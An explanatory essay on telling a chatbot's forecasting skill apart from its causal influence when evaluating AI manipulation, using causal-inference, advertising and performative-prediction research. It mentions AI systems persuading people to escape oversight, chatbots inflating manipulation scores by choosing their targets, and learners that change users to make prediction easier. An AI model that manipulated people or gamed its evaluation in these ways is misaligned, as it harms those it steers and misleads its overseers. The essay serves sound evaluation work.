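# Telling prediction apart from causal influence in evaluations of AI manipulation

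## What is the difference between predicting a belief and changing one?

An evaluation of AI manipulation tests whether an AI model, usually a chatbot, can move people towards beliefs or choices that someone else has picked. Researchers typically let the model talk with volunteers, ask the volunteers afterwards what they think, and score the model on how often the volunteers' answers match the model's goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, found that a range of laboratory studies measured shifts in belief, but that evidence from real-world settings remains limited.

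Influence and prediction skill are different abilities, and either can raise a model's score on a manipulation evaluation. Influence is the difference between what people believe after the model acts and what the same people would have believed if it had not acted. Prediction skill is how accurately the model forecasts what people believe or will choose if it does nothing. A model that is allowed to choose which people or topics it is tested on can score well through prediction skill alone.

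Suppose two models play a game in which each wins a point whenever a person ends up rejecting a statement. Model A picks its own statements, choosing ones that 60 of 100 people would reject without a chat. After chatting with Model A, 64 reject them. Model B gets random statements, which 30 of 100 people would reject without a chat and 45 reject after one.

| Out of 100 people | Model A | Model B |
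|---|---|---|
| Reject the statement with no chat | 60 | 30 |
| Reject it after the chat (the score) | 64 | 45 |
| Minds changed, on balance | 4 | 15 |

Model A wins by 64 to 45, though it changed 4 minds and Model B changed 15. Model A was 30 points ahead before the chats began because of the statements it chose. Model B's chats then changed 11 more minds than Model A's, which cut the lead to 19. The score doesn't show this, because a rejection that would have happened anyway earns the same point as one the chat caused.

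### Two possible answers, only one of them observed

The example supplies the top row of the table, but a real evaluator has to find it out, which is harder than it looks. The standard explanation uses the statistician Donald Rubin's model of cause and effect, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) presents in a simplified form. Each person has two potential outcomes: the answer she would give after the chat, Y(chat), and the answer she would give without it, Y(no chat). An outcome is 1 if she rejects the statement and 0 if she accepts it. The effect of the chat on her is Y(chat) − Y(no chat).

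That allows for four kinds of people. Some reject the statement with or without the chat and some accept it either way, and for both the effect is 0. Some reject it only because of the chat, an effect of +1, and some accept it only because of the chat, an effect of −1. Influence is the difference between a person's two answers, while prediction skill concerns only Y(no chat).

A person either had the chat or did not, so we can never observe the answer she would have given in the other case, which is called the counterfactual. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. No one can ever learn how that child would have scored after a year on the old one. The problem applies even to flicking a light switch. We credit the switch with lighting the lamp only because we assume the lamp would otherwise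 have stayed dark, and we would trust that assumption less if the lamp had been flickering on its own all evening.

An evaluator makes the same assumption when they ask people for their opinion before and after a chat and attribute the difference to the model. They treat the first answer as the one people would have given later without the chat. According to Holland, this requires that the answer not depend on when the question is asked, and that asking it once not affect the second answer. These conditions usually hold for lamps, but less often for people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object to using a person's initial state as the baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, as when they read the news.

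Holland's way out is to give up on the individual and ask about the average. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between people's outcomes with and without the treatment:

average treatment effect = mean of Y(chat) − mean of Y(no chat)

The effect is 4 points out of 100 for Model A and 15 for Model B. Writing it as a difference between two means is useful because the means can come from different people. The first mean comes from a group that has the chat, and the second from a group that doesn't.

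This comparison works only if the two groups would have given similar answers under the same conditions, and random assignment makes that reasonable to believe. Suppose 200 people each face a statement that Model A has already picked, and a coin toss for each person decides who gets the chat. The toss is unrelated to anyone's opinions, so the people who would reject the statement either way and the people who are wavering may both be split roughly equally between the groups. The group without the chat then shows, on average, how the other group would have answered without it. About 60 in 100 people in the group without the chat will reject the statement, and the evaluator can subtract that from the 64 in 100 who reject it after the chat.

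Without the coin, the comparison mixes two quantities. Holland's algebra separates them:

observed difference = effect of the chat + difference that existed already

An evaluator might compare the 64 people who reject Model A's statements after a chat with the 30 who reject random statements without one. Of the 34-point difference, 4 points are the effect of the chat and 30 were there from the start. Holland derives this split for the case in which everyone responds alike. Where people respond differently, the first part is the average effect among those who had the chat. Randomisation makes the second part zero on average, but chance differences remain. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so Model A's 4-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing that error to one point would take about 4,700 people per group.

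An average also gives little information about individuals. Model A's 4 could mean that it won over four people and lost none, or that it won over fourteen and drove ten the other way. Those would be very different chatbots with the same average treatment effect. The figure also depends on what the model is compared with, since, as Holland stressed, the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A model that changes four minds compared with no chat might change none compared with a good leaflet.

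### Forecasting that leaves people as they were

Statisticians have long distinguished prediction from causal inference. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with an old example. European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the difference formally. A predictive rule minimises the expected error between forecast and outcome, while a causal analysis may aim to estimate the average treatment effect, and success at either task does not establish success at the other.

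Fernández-Loría (2025) argues in *Causal Inference Isn't Special* that causal inference is itself a form of prediction. Both use known outcomes to learn about unknown ones, and in causal inference the unknown outcome is the one under a condition that the person did not receive. This seems right, but the two kinds of forecast still can't be checked in the same way. An evaluator can check a forecast of what someone will say if left alone by leaving her alone and then asking her. A forecast of how far a chat would move her can't be checked this way, because the evaluator can observe her answer with the chat or without it, but never both. A good record on the first kind of forecast, such as Model A's, is therefore no evidence about the second.

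AI models can already predict people's answers fairly well without any attempt to change them. Researchers build "digital twins", which are models given one person's real answers and then asked new questions in that person's place. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment that divided each twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which the real participant reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1.0 therefore means the twin predicted the person's answers as accurately as the person reproduced them. On the General Social Survey, twins built from an interview scored 0.83, those built from an interview and survey answers scored 0.86, and those built from demographic facts alone scored 0.74.

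High scores of this kind need not reflect much insight into individuals either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins given a full personal profile had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics and 0.629 for random guessing. That would be enough for Model A, which only has to predict which statements most people of a certain kind reject.

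### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

So far, "influence" has meant any effect on belief, good or bad. Persuasion is any communication aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, by fair or unfair means. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls rational persuasion. In the broader sense, manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their biases.

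There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts the main accounts into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Many definitions rely on secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions obscured. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would call nagging manipulative. Defining manipulation as all non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

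With AI, it is unclear whether manipulation requires intent. A program that tests many versions of a screen and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest could settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a human designer used them. Philosophers disagree on whether this is manipulation, something similar to it, or a failing of the program's designer. Carroll and Chan's group treat intent as one of four separate dimensions of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. A definition based on how the influence works, like the one above, can leave the question of intent open.

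A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters people's choices without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no consensus has emerged on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Nudges matter to measurement because they can change what people do without changing their stated beliefs, as when a diner takes the fruit at eye level but thinks no better of fruit than before.

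The average treatment effect doesn't capture any of these distinctions. Model B changed 15 minds, and that figure would be the same whether it gave accurate evidence, invented a statistic, or made people feel stupid for disagreeing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges this limit in its own belief-change measure, which it labels "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. A charge of successful manipulation needs evidence that the model caused the change and that it did so by unfair means. A transcript can help show unfair means, but it cannot establish that the model caused the change, since a conversation full of unfair tactics may have changed no one's mind.

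### Why the difference matters for safety

Influence and prediction skill create different dangers. The harms that the *International AI Safety Report* lists under manipulation, such as fraud, the spread of extremist views, and AI systems using persuasion to escape human oversight, mostly depend on changing what people think or do, so Model B is the one to worry about here. The proposed remedies target the model's output, either by training it not to produce manipulative text or by monitoring for such text. The *Report* judges the evidence for these remedies mixed.

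They would do little about Model A, because its advantage arises before the first message. The risk comes from what the model can infer about people and its freedom to choose among them, even if its chats are civil. The sensible controls are therefore limits on personal data and on who picks the targets and topics. A developer who trusted the raw scores would mistakenly retrain the way Model A talks and release Model B as the milder of the two.

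Training can also turn a prediction task into a source of influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a news recommender rewarded for guessing what users will click can improve by guessing better or by changing its users until they are easier to guess. To test which of these a learning algorithm does, the researchers had it predict two noisy numbers that both averaged zero, so the intended solution was to guess zero for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less noisy in the next round, which reduced later errors. Learners trained in the ordinary way kept to the intended solution. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, many learners began making guesses that were less accurate at the time but made later rounds easier. In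 a simulated news service, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

These experiments used toy environments with artificial users, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The results suggest removing the reward for changing people while leaving the forecasting alone. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service. Carroll and colleagues list other options, including penalising influence directly and having the system plan as though its outputs had no effect on the user.

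Skill at prediction can be dangerous even on its own, because it can guide influence. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps in a conversation, but in some cases its usefulness is clear without an experiment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. She only needs to forecast the rain, because she already knows what umbrellas do. Similarly, a swindler with a script that reliably works on recently bereaved people only needs to identify them. Forecasting is less useful when nobody knows in advance whom a message will move. A campaigner can use Model A to learn that 60 people in 100 need no convincing. To find out which of the other 40 would change their minds, the campaigner needs to know how each would answer both with and without the message. Skill at predicting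 their answers without the message does not provide their answers with it.

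## How can a manipulation score rise when nobody has changed their mind?

Model A in the earlier example won mostly through its choice of statements, but its chats did change four minds. A chatbot whose conversations have no effect on anyone can still earn a high score if it picks topics on which people are split, or people who already lean its way. It can also score high if the evaluator counts changes in noisy answers, or if opinion drifts during the study.

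### Choosing the topics and the people

An evaluator who worries that chatbots set people against each other might give a model a point whenever two people who chatted with it separately give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If the chats change nobody's answer and a share p of the public would say yes, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% on a question where 90% would say yes, and 50% on an evenly split question. A chatbot that can choose its topics can therefore raise its score from 18% to 50% without any skill in conversation, as long as it can roughly predict which questions already divide people.

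A chatbot can also raise its score by choosing whom to talk to. Suppose 300 of 1,000 volunteers already favour a policy, and the chatbot reads everyone's profile before picking 100 of them. If 80 of those it picks are existing supporters and nobody changes their mind, 80% will favour the policy after the chat, compared with about 30% for a chatbot assigned volunteers at random. Choosing when to speak can have the same effect. A shopping assistant that recommends an item only after someone has put it in their basket will have a high sales rate, even if its recommendations have no effect.

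The obvious remedy is to also ask people for their opinion before the chat and give points only for changes. Volunteers who openly supported the policy from the start then no longer raise the score, but the score depends on how consistently people answer.

### Noisy answers near the midpoint

Many evaluations ask for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and an evaluator might count a "flip" whenever someone starts below 50 and ends above it. Suppose a person's settled view is 45, but her answers vary a little with her mood, how she reads the question and where she drops the slider. If each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, it lands above 50 when the error exceeds +5, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time. Because the errors are independent, that probability doesn't depend on her first answer. So when her first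 answer is below 50, her second will be above 50 about 31% of the time, and the evaluator will count a flip although her view never changed.

Among 1,000 such people, about 691 would start below the midpoint, and 213 of them would cross above it. Of the 309 who started above it, 213 would cross below it. An evaluator who subtracted one count from the other would correctly report no change. The error arises whenever a study admits only people who disagree with the model's goal at the start, because it then counts crossings in only one direction.

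Measuring the average shift instead of counting flips does not solve the problem. People who start below 50 average about 40 on the first reading and 45 on the second, so they seem to have moved 5 points towards the model's side. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme or borderline first reading to be followed by one nearer the average.

People whose views are closer to the midpoint produce more false flips. With the same error, someone whose settled view is 30 flips only about 2% of the time, while someone at 48 flips 42% of the time. A chatbot that can identify people near the midpoint will therefore score more flips than one that can't, even if neither persuades anyone. Averaging four questions with independent errors would halve the standard deviation and cut the 31% to 16%. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation also counts midpoint crossings, but its control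 group accounts for this noise.

People's beliefs fluctuate enough for this to matter. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) examines whether correcting a false claim can make people believe it more. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. One claim was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Only some participants read a correction straight after their first rating.

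The researchers counted how often belief rose by two points or more. In the first experiment, this happened in about 13% of cases after a correction and in 24% of cases among people who had read no correction, so the corrections roughly halved the frequency of these rises. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Without the comparison group, the 13% would have looked like a backfire effect.

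Ratings rose after a correction, or "backfired," most often for the claims that people rated least consistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues used only the participants who had received no corrections to measure each claim's test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's second ratings tracked their first. The correlation between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Members of the same team had found in an earlier review that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, though these made up only half of the measures reviewed.

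Low reliability has two possible causes. The question may measure people's views poorly, in which case asking several questions will help. But people may also have no well-formed view, and then even a better question would have no stable value to measure. In these experiments, answers about unfamiliar claims were also less reliable, so an evaluator who picks obscure claims in the hope of finding people with open minds should expect many flips that no one caused.

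### Opinions that drift

Counting crossings in both directions removes the effect of noise in the example above, but not the effect of drift. Suppose a week of news coverage moves everyone's settled view from 45 to 48 between the two readings. The share of people starting below 50 who end above it rises from 31% to 42%. Even after subtracting those who crossed the other way, 11 more people in every 100 are above the midpoint than before. If the chatbot talked to them during that week, anyone relying on a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the news coverage's effect to the chatbot.

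The study itself can cause drift. Swire-Thompson's uncorrected participants had only read and rated the false claims, yet when they rated them again three weeks later, they believed them slightly more, by 0.22 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The researchers attributed this to the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer because people have seen it before. Some of the rises in the uncorrected group were therefore probably drift rather than noise, and a chatbot tested in the same way on the same claims would have received credit for both.

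### Friends who resemble each other

Researchers who study social networks have long faced the selection problem. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse had recently become obese. Habits may spread from person to person, or the pattern may come from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Two friends who both love fried food may gain weight at the same time without either influencing the other.

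Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) tried to separate two explanations for the spread of an app: influence between friends, and homophily, the tendency of similar people to be friends. They compared users whose friends had adopted the app with similar users whose friends had not. If the first group adopts more often only because of the kind of people in it, the gap should shrink when similar users are compared. According to *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, a later paper on the same problem, Aral and his colleagues attributed at least half of the observed adoptions to homophily.

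The "at least" is there because researchers can match people only on what they have recorded. Friends may also share unrecorded tastes, and the effect of those tastes stays in the estimate of influence after matching. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved a general version of this point, which *Beyond Contagion* summarises. If a hidden trait both brings people together and affects their behaviour, researchers cannot tell its effect from contagion using observational data unless they add assumptions from outside the data.

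But better prediction can also shrink the error. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (2020), Easley, Patacchini and colleagues used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier choices, then matched people on those preferences. This reduced the estimated effect of peers significantly more than matching on the earlier choices directly. Analyses that ignored earlier choices greatly overstated peer influence. Much of what looks like influence is behaviour that a good forecaster could have predicted. A chatbot's forecasting skill can therefore raise its manipulation score without changing anyone's mind, but an evaluator can use the same skill to reduce the error.

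Social influence can still be real, and Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, used the weather to isolate it. Rain in one city keeps a runner at home but leaves the roads dry for her friend in another. If the friend also runs less that day, their shared love of running can't explain it. Using five years of records from about 1.1 million runners, they found that exercise is contagious. Less active runners influenced more active ones but not the reverse, and women influenced both sexes while men influenced only men. A simple correlation between friends' mileage would have combined this influence with runners' tendency to befriend other runners.

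### Advertisements for people who would have bought anyway

For a long time, many advertisers confused finding customers with persuading them, despite having a strong financial reason to tell the two apart. When someone searches for "eBay" and clicks on an eBay advertisement at the top of the results, the company pays for the click and may then record a sale. But she was already on her way to eBay, so the advertisement found a customer without persuading her, much as the chatbot in the example above found people who already supported the policy.

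Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the returns on search advertisements in a series of large field experiments at eBay. The true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates suggested, because people click on search advertisements when they already intend to buy. Advertisements tied to the brand's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. For other search terms, the advertisements influenced new and infrequent users. But most of the money went on frequent users, whose purchases were the easiest to predict and were not affected by the advertisements, and average returns were negative.

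Adjusting for what is known about each user can give a very different answer from an experiment. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) tested such adjustments against 15 randomised experiments on Facebook in the United States. Each experiment gave a trustworthy estimate of the campaign's effect, because chance had decided who was eligible to see it. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover that estimate with standard matching and regression methods, which compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not. These methods tended to overestimate the effect. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

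This comparison makes advertising look more effective than it is, because people who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online. The delivery system widens the difference by directing advertisements towards users it predicts will buy. Even Facebook's unusually rich user records were not enough to correct for this selection. In a follow-up, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler (2022) tried newer machine-learning methods on 663 experiments, with a median of about 7.3 million users per campaign, and still could not reliably estimate a campaign's causal effect. An AI evaluator who hopes to correct for a chatbot's choice of targets with a short questionnaire about age, sex and politics has far less information.

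### The Facebook personality campaigns

Selection can also distort a comparison between two messages, and this was the subject of a dispute over psychologically targeted advertising. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook campaigns to test whether people respond more to advertisements that suit their personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted users by their Likes. From a database of users who had taken a personality test, they selected Likes that were typical of each personality type, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

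In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, Matz and colleagues wrote advertisements for introverts and for extraverts and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing an advertisement that matched their presumed personality, compared with 10 after a mismatched one, though matching made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching raised the odds of a click by 38% and of an installation by 31%. In the third, they rewrote a puzzle game's advertisement for an audience they judged to be introverted, which raised the odds of installation by 15% over the company's usual text.

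Showing two kinds of advertisement to each of two audiences rules out some simple explanations. If one advertisement were better written, it should have sold more to both audiences, and if one audience were keener on make-up, it should have bought more whichever advertisement it saw. But Facebook's delivery system, not the researchers, chose which members of each audience saw which advertisement, and it is designed to find the people most likely to respond to each one. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that this could have confounded the results. If the system found keener shoppers for the matched advertisements than for the mismatched ones, purchases would differ even if the wording had no effect.

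In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to account for this pattern of results. The published counts partly support each side. In the beauty campaign, the four groups were similar in size, between about 762,000 and 814,000 women, although groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people in the audience low in openness to experience saw the matched advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such a split. Differences in budget or bidding might explain it, and it doesn't prove that the larger group liked crosswords more. But the campaign's effect on installations came from this audience. The high-openness audience, which was divided almost evenly,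 showed no significant difference.

Later work has made the objection look stronger. *Discrimination Through Optimization* showed that an advertisement's content and its budget each affect which groups of Facebook users see it, even when the advertiser intends no such difference. Braun and Schwartz (2024) documented this "divergent delivery" during an online experiment and explained how it can distort the size of a difference between two advertisements, or even reverse it. An invented example shows how a reversal happens:

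| | Keen shoppers who buy | Reluctant shoppers who buy | Share of viewers who are keen | Overall purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement X | 10% | 2% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Advertisement Y | 9% | 1% | 80% | 7.4% |

X works better on both kinds of shopper, but Y appears twice as good because the system showed it mostly to keen shoppers. Two chatbots that choose their own targets could be ranked in the wrong order for the same reason.

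*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the problem. Most of the team were Meta employees, but it also included Gordon, one of the three critics of 2018. They compared two kinds of test that Meta offers. A Lift test has a control group that cannot see the campaign. The delivery system treats these users like everyone else until just before the advertisement would appear, then shows them the next one in line. An A/B test compares two campaigns and has no such control group. The researchers measured differences between the groups on 86 user characteristics, including 72 that summarise what Meta's system uses to target people, and treated a gap of more than 0.2 standard deviations as meaningful. In 3,204 Lift tests, 0.16% of the gaps were that large, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

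Burtch and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in A/B tests. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know how each will perform with the delivery system running, and finding receptive people is part of that performance. This is a reasonable position for an advertiser, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what effect the words had. The imbalance disappeared when the competing campaigns had identical settings for audience, budget, bidding and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of that condition, and a search over two years found only 17 more.

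The 2017 campaigns compared advertisements with one another and had no group that saw no advertisement, so they had the weakness of A/B tests. Matching the message to the personality may well have caused some of the extra purchases. But the data can't show how many of the five extra buyers per 100,000 were persuaded by the wording and how many were likely buyers whom the delivery system had found.

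### Scoring people the model never contacted

Lift tests and the eBay experiments suggest that the coin toss described earlier for Model A's statements can be used to check any manipulation score. The model would choose its people, topics and moments as usual, but evaluators would cancel some of the chosen conversations at random, before any contact. They would then ask the people in the cancelled conversations the same questions, at the same times, as everyone else, and apply the same scoring rule to their answers. If 31% of these people "flip", compared with 35% of those who chatted, the model's influence is about 4 percentage points, subject to chance.

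The people held back must be ones the chatbot chose. Comparing its 100 chosen volunteers with a random sample of the 1,000 would repeat the mistake of comparing Model A's statements with random ones, and would credit the chatbot with 50 points of persuasion.

Evaluators can do part of this check without new participants. They can apply the scoring rule to any survey that asked the same people the same question twice, such as the ratings from Swire-Thompson's uncorrected group, and see how many points the rule gives for noise and drift. If it gives too many, they can change it before testing any model. Old surveys can't show how well a new model picks its targets, so that part of the baseline has to come from people the model chose but did not interact with.

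## How can forecasting and steering be written as separate quantities?

An evaluator can randomly cancel some of the conversations a chatbot has chosen to have, to learn how the people the chatbot picked answer with and without a chat. Researchers in machine learning and economics have developed several ways to turn these results into separate measures of forecasting and influence.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

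A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative" and gives two examples. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it and creates traffic.

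The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose a pollster announces that a share x of the public will reject a statement, and because people partly follow the crowd, the share who then reject it is 0.3 + 0.5x. Announcing 20% leads to 40%, and announcing 90% leads to 75%, but announcing 60% leads to exactly 60%. A pollster who announced 60% would be exactly right, even though only 30% would have rejected the statement if she had announced zero. An accurate record therefore can't show that a forecaster had no influence on the outcome.

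A forecast can also look wrong because someone acted on it. Many American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) points out that if the help works, a correct prediction will look like a mistake.

### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the error of a deployed model into two parts. Let θ be the model under test and φ the model that was in use before it. R(φ, θ) is the average error θ would make on people as they behave under φ. R(θ, θ) is its average error on people as they behave once θ itself is in use, which is its performative risk, PR(θ). Then

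PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + (R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ))

The first term, learning, measures how well θ predicts people it has not affected. The term in brackets, steering, measures how much harder or easier people become to predict because of θ. The equation is true by construction, since it only adds and subtracts R(φ, θ), but it separates two ways of getting a low error.

Suppose Models A and B from the first example each predict that everyone will reject their statements, and let φ be a chatbot that presents the same statements and stays silent. Of every 100 people facing Model A's statements, 40 accept them without a chat and 36 after one, so Model A's error falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

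| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: error on people left alone | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Steering: change in error due to the chats | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Performative risk: error after the chats | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Model A has the lower total error only because of its learning term. Here the steering terms equal the two average treatment effects with the sign reversed, because both models always predict rejection. In general, the steering term measures how much the model's error changes rather than how many people change. If Model A's chats moved ten people towards rejection and ten away from it, its steering term would be zero. The term can also be positive, meaning that steering increases the error, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be clear.

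The split between forecasting and steering also depends on the choice of φ. If φ were a silent chatbot with randomly chosen statements, Model A's advantage from choosing its own statements would count as steering. Hardt and colleagues fix the set of participants before comparing any actions, and an evaluator has to fix the statements as well.

Kim and Perdomo describe both forecasting and steering with one function, p\*(x, ŷ), the probability that person x ends up with a given outcome if the system takes decision ŷ. For a chatbot, forecasting skill is how well it estimates p\*(x, no chat), and influence is p\*(x, chat) − p\*(x, no chat). The same function can be used to make accurate forecasts or to pursue a particular outcome regardless of accuracy. They proved that a fairly simple approximation to it can support near-optimal decisions for many such goals at once, and that an algorithm can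 learn one from data in which decisions were randomly assigned. Records of conversations that the chatbot chose for itself don't meet that condition.

Steering can also make a model's test results misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a routing app tested on drivers in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users make the app's predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The paper derives limits on how far a model's error can differ between the two groups, and these limits loosen as the predictions change more people's behaviour. It illustrates this with German employment records, in a case where predictions of long-term unemployment decide who gets job training. A chatbot that seems to predict its pilot users well may similarly have been steering them, and may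 predict everyone else less well.

### Performative power

To measure how far a firm can move people, whether or not this makes them easier to predict, Hardt and colleagues define its performative power:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people and F is the set of actions the firm can take. For each person u, z(u) is how she behaves now, z_f(u) is how she would behave if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula averages that distance over everyone for each action, then takes the largest of those averages (strictly, the supremum, or least upper bound).

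An experiment usually tests one action, such as one chatbot with one set of instructions. That action's effect can't exceed that of the most effective one, so it gives a lower bound on P. The bound may also be low because distances count movement in either direction, whereas opposite movements cancel in an average treatment effect. If dist is 1 when a person's answer changes and 0 otherwise, Model A's effect of 4 points shows that its developer's performative power is at least 0.04. Chance can push an estimate above the true effect, so a cautious evaluator would use the bottom of the confidence interval.

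A large effect shows that a chatbot has the power to influence people, but the chatbot may have that power even when the measured effect is small. A developer who finds that it influences nobody under one set of instructions has learned little about what it could do under another.

Hardt and colleagues applied this reasoning to an earlier study of search advertising, which had found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per impression, or 21% of the second slot's average of about 0.023. If what one user sees doesn't affect what another clicks, the search engine's power over clicks is at least 0.0048. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) later measured this kind of power directly in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results in the background, and analysed tens of thousands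 of clicks.

Performative power also depends on the alternatives people have. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and that competition between just two firms can reduce each firm's power to zero. A chatbot might likewise have much more power over people who consult nothing else than over people who check its answers elsewhere.

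### The persuasion rate

Moving four people in 100 is a bigger achievement when only ten were left to convince than when ninety were. Economists adjust for this with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and were not already doing what it asks:

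f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the requested action, and e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message. The share who would take the action if there were no message is y_0. Researchers who can't observe y_0 use y_C instead.

The adjustment can be large. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a campaign posts leaflets that raise turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treatment group received a leaflet, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. If everyone has the chat they were assigned, the rate is 10% for Model A (4 of 40 people) and 21% for Model B (15 of 70). Model B's unadjusted effect is almost four times Model A's, but its persuasion rate is only about twice as high, because Model A had fewer people left to convince.

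Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, defined the rate causally, as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that she would not have acted without it. They proved that the common formula does not, in general, estimate this rate for any population. It fails because it combines quantities for two different groups. Dividing by e_T − e_C gives the average effect on people who receive the message only because the researchers assigned them to it, while 1 − y_0 is the share of unconvinced people in the whole population.

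Suppose 50 of 100 people open their post and the other 50 throw it away. Without a leaflet, 10 of the openers and 40 of the others would vote. The leaflet persuades 20 of the 40 openers who would have stayed at home, so turnout rises from 50% to 70%. The formula gives 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 80%, but the true rate among openers is 20/40, or 50%. Even if the leaflet would have persuaded all ten non-voters who threw it away, the rate for the whole population would be only 30/50, or 60%.

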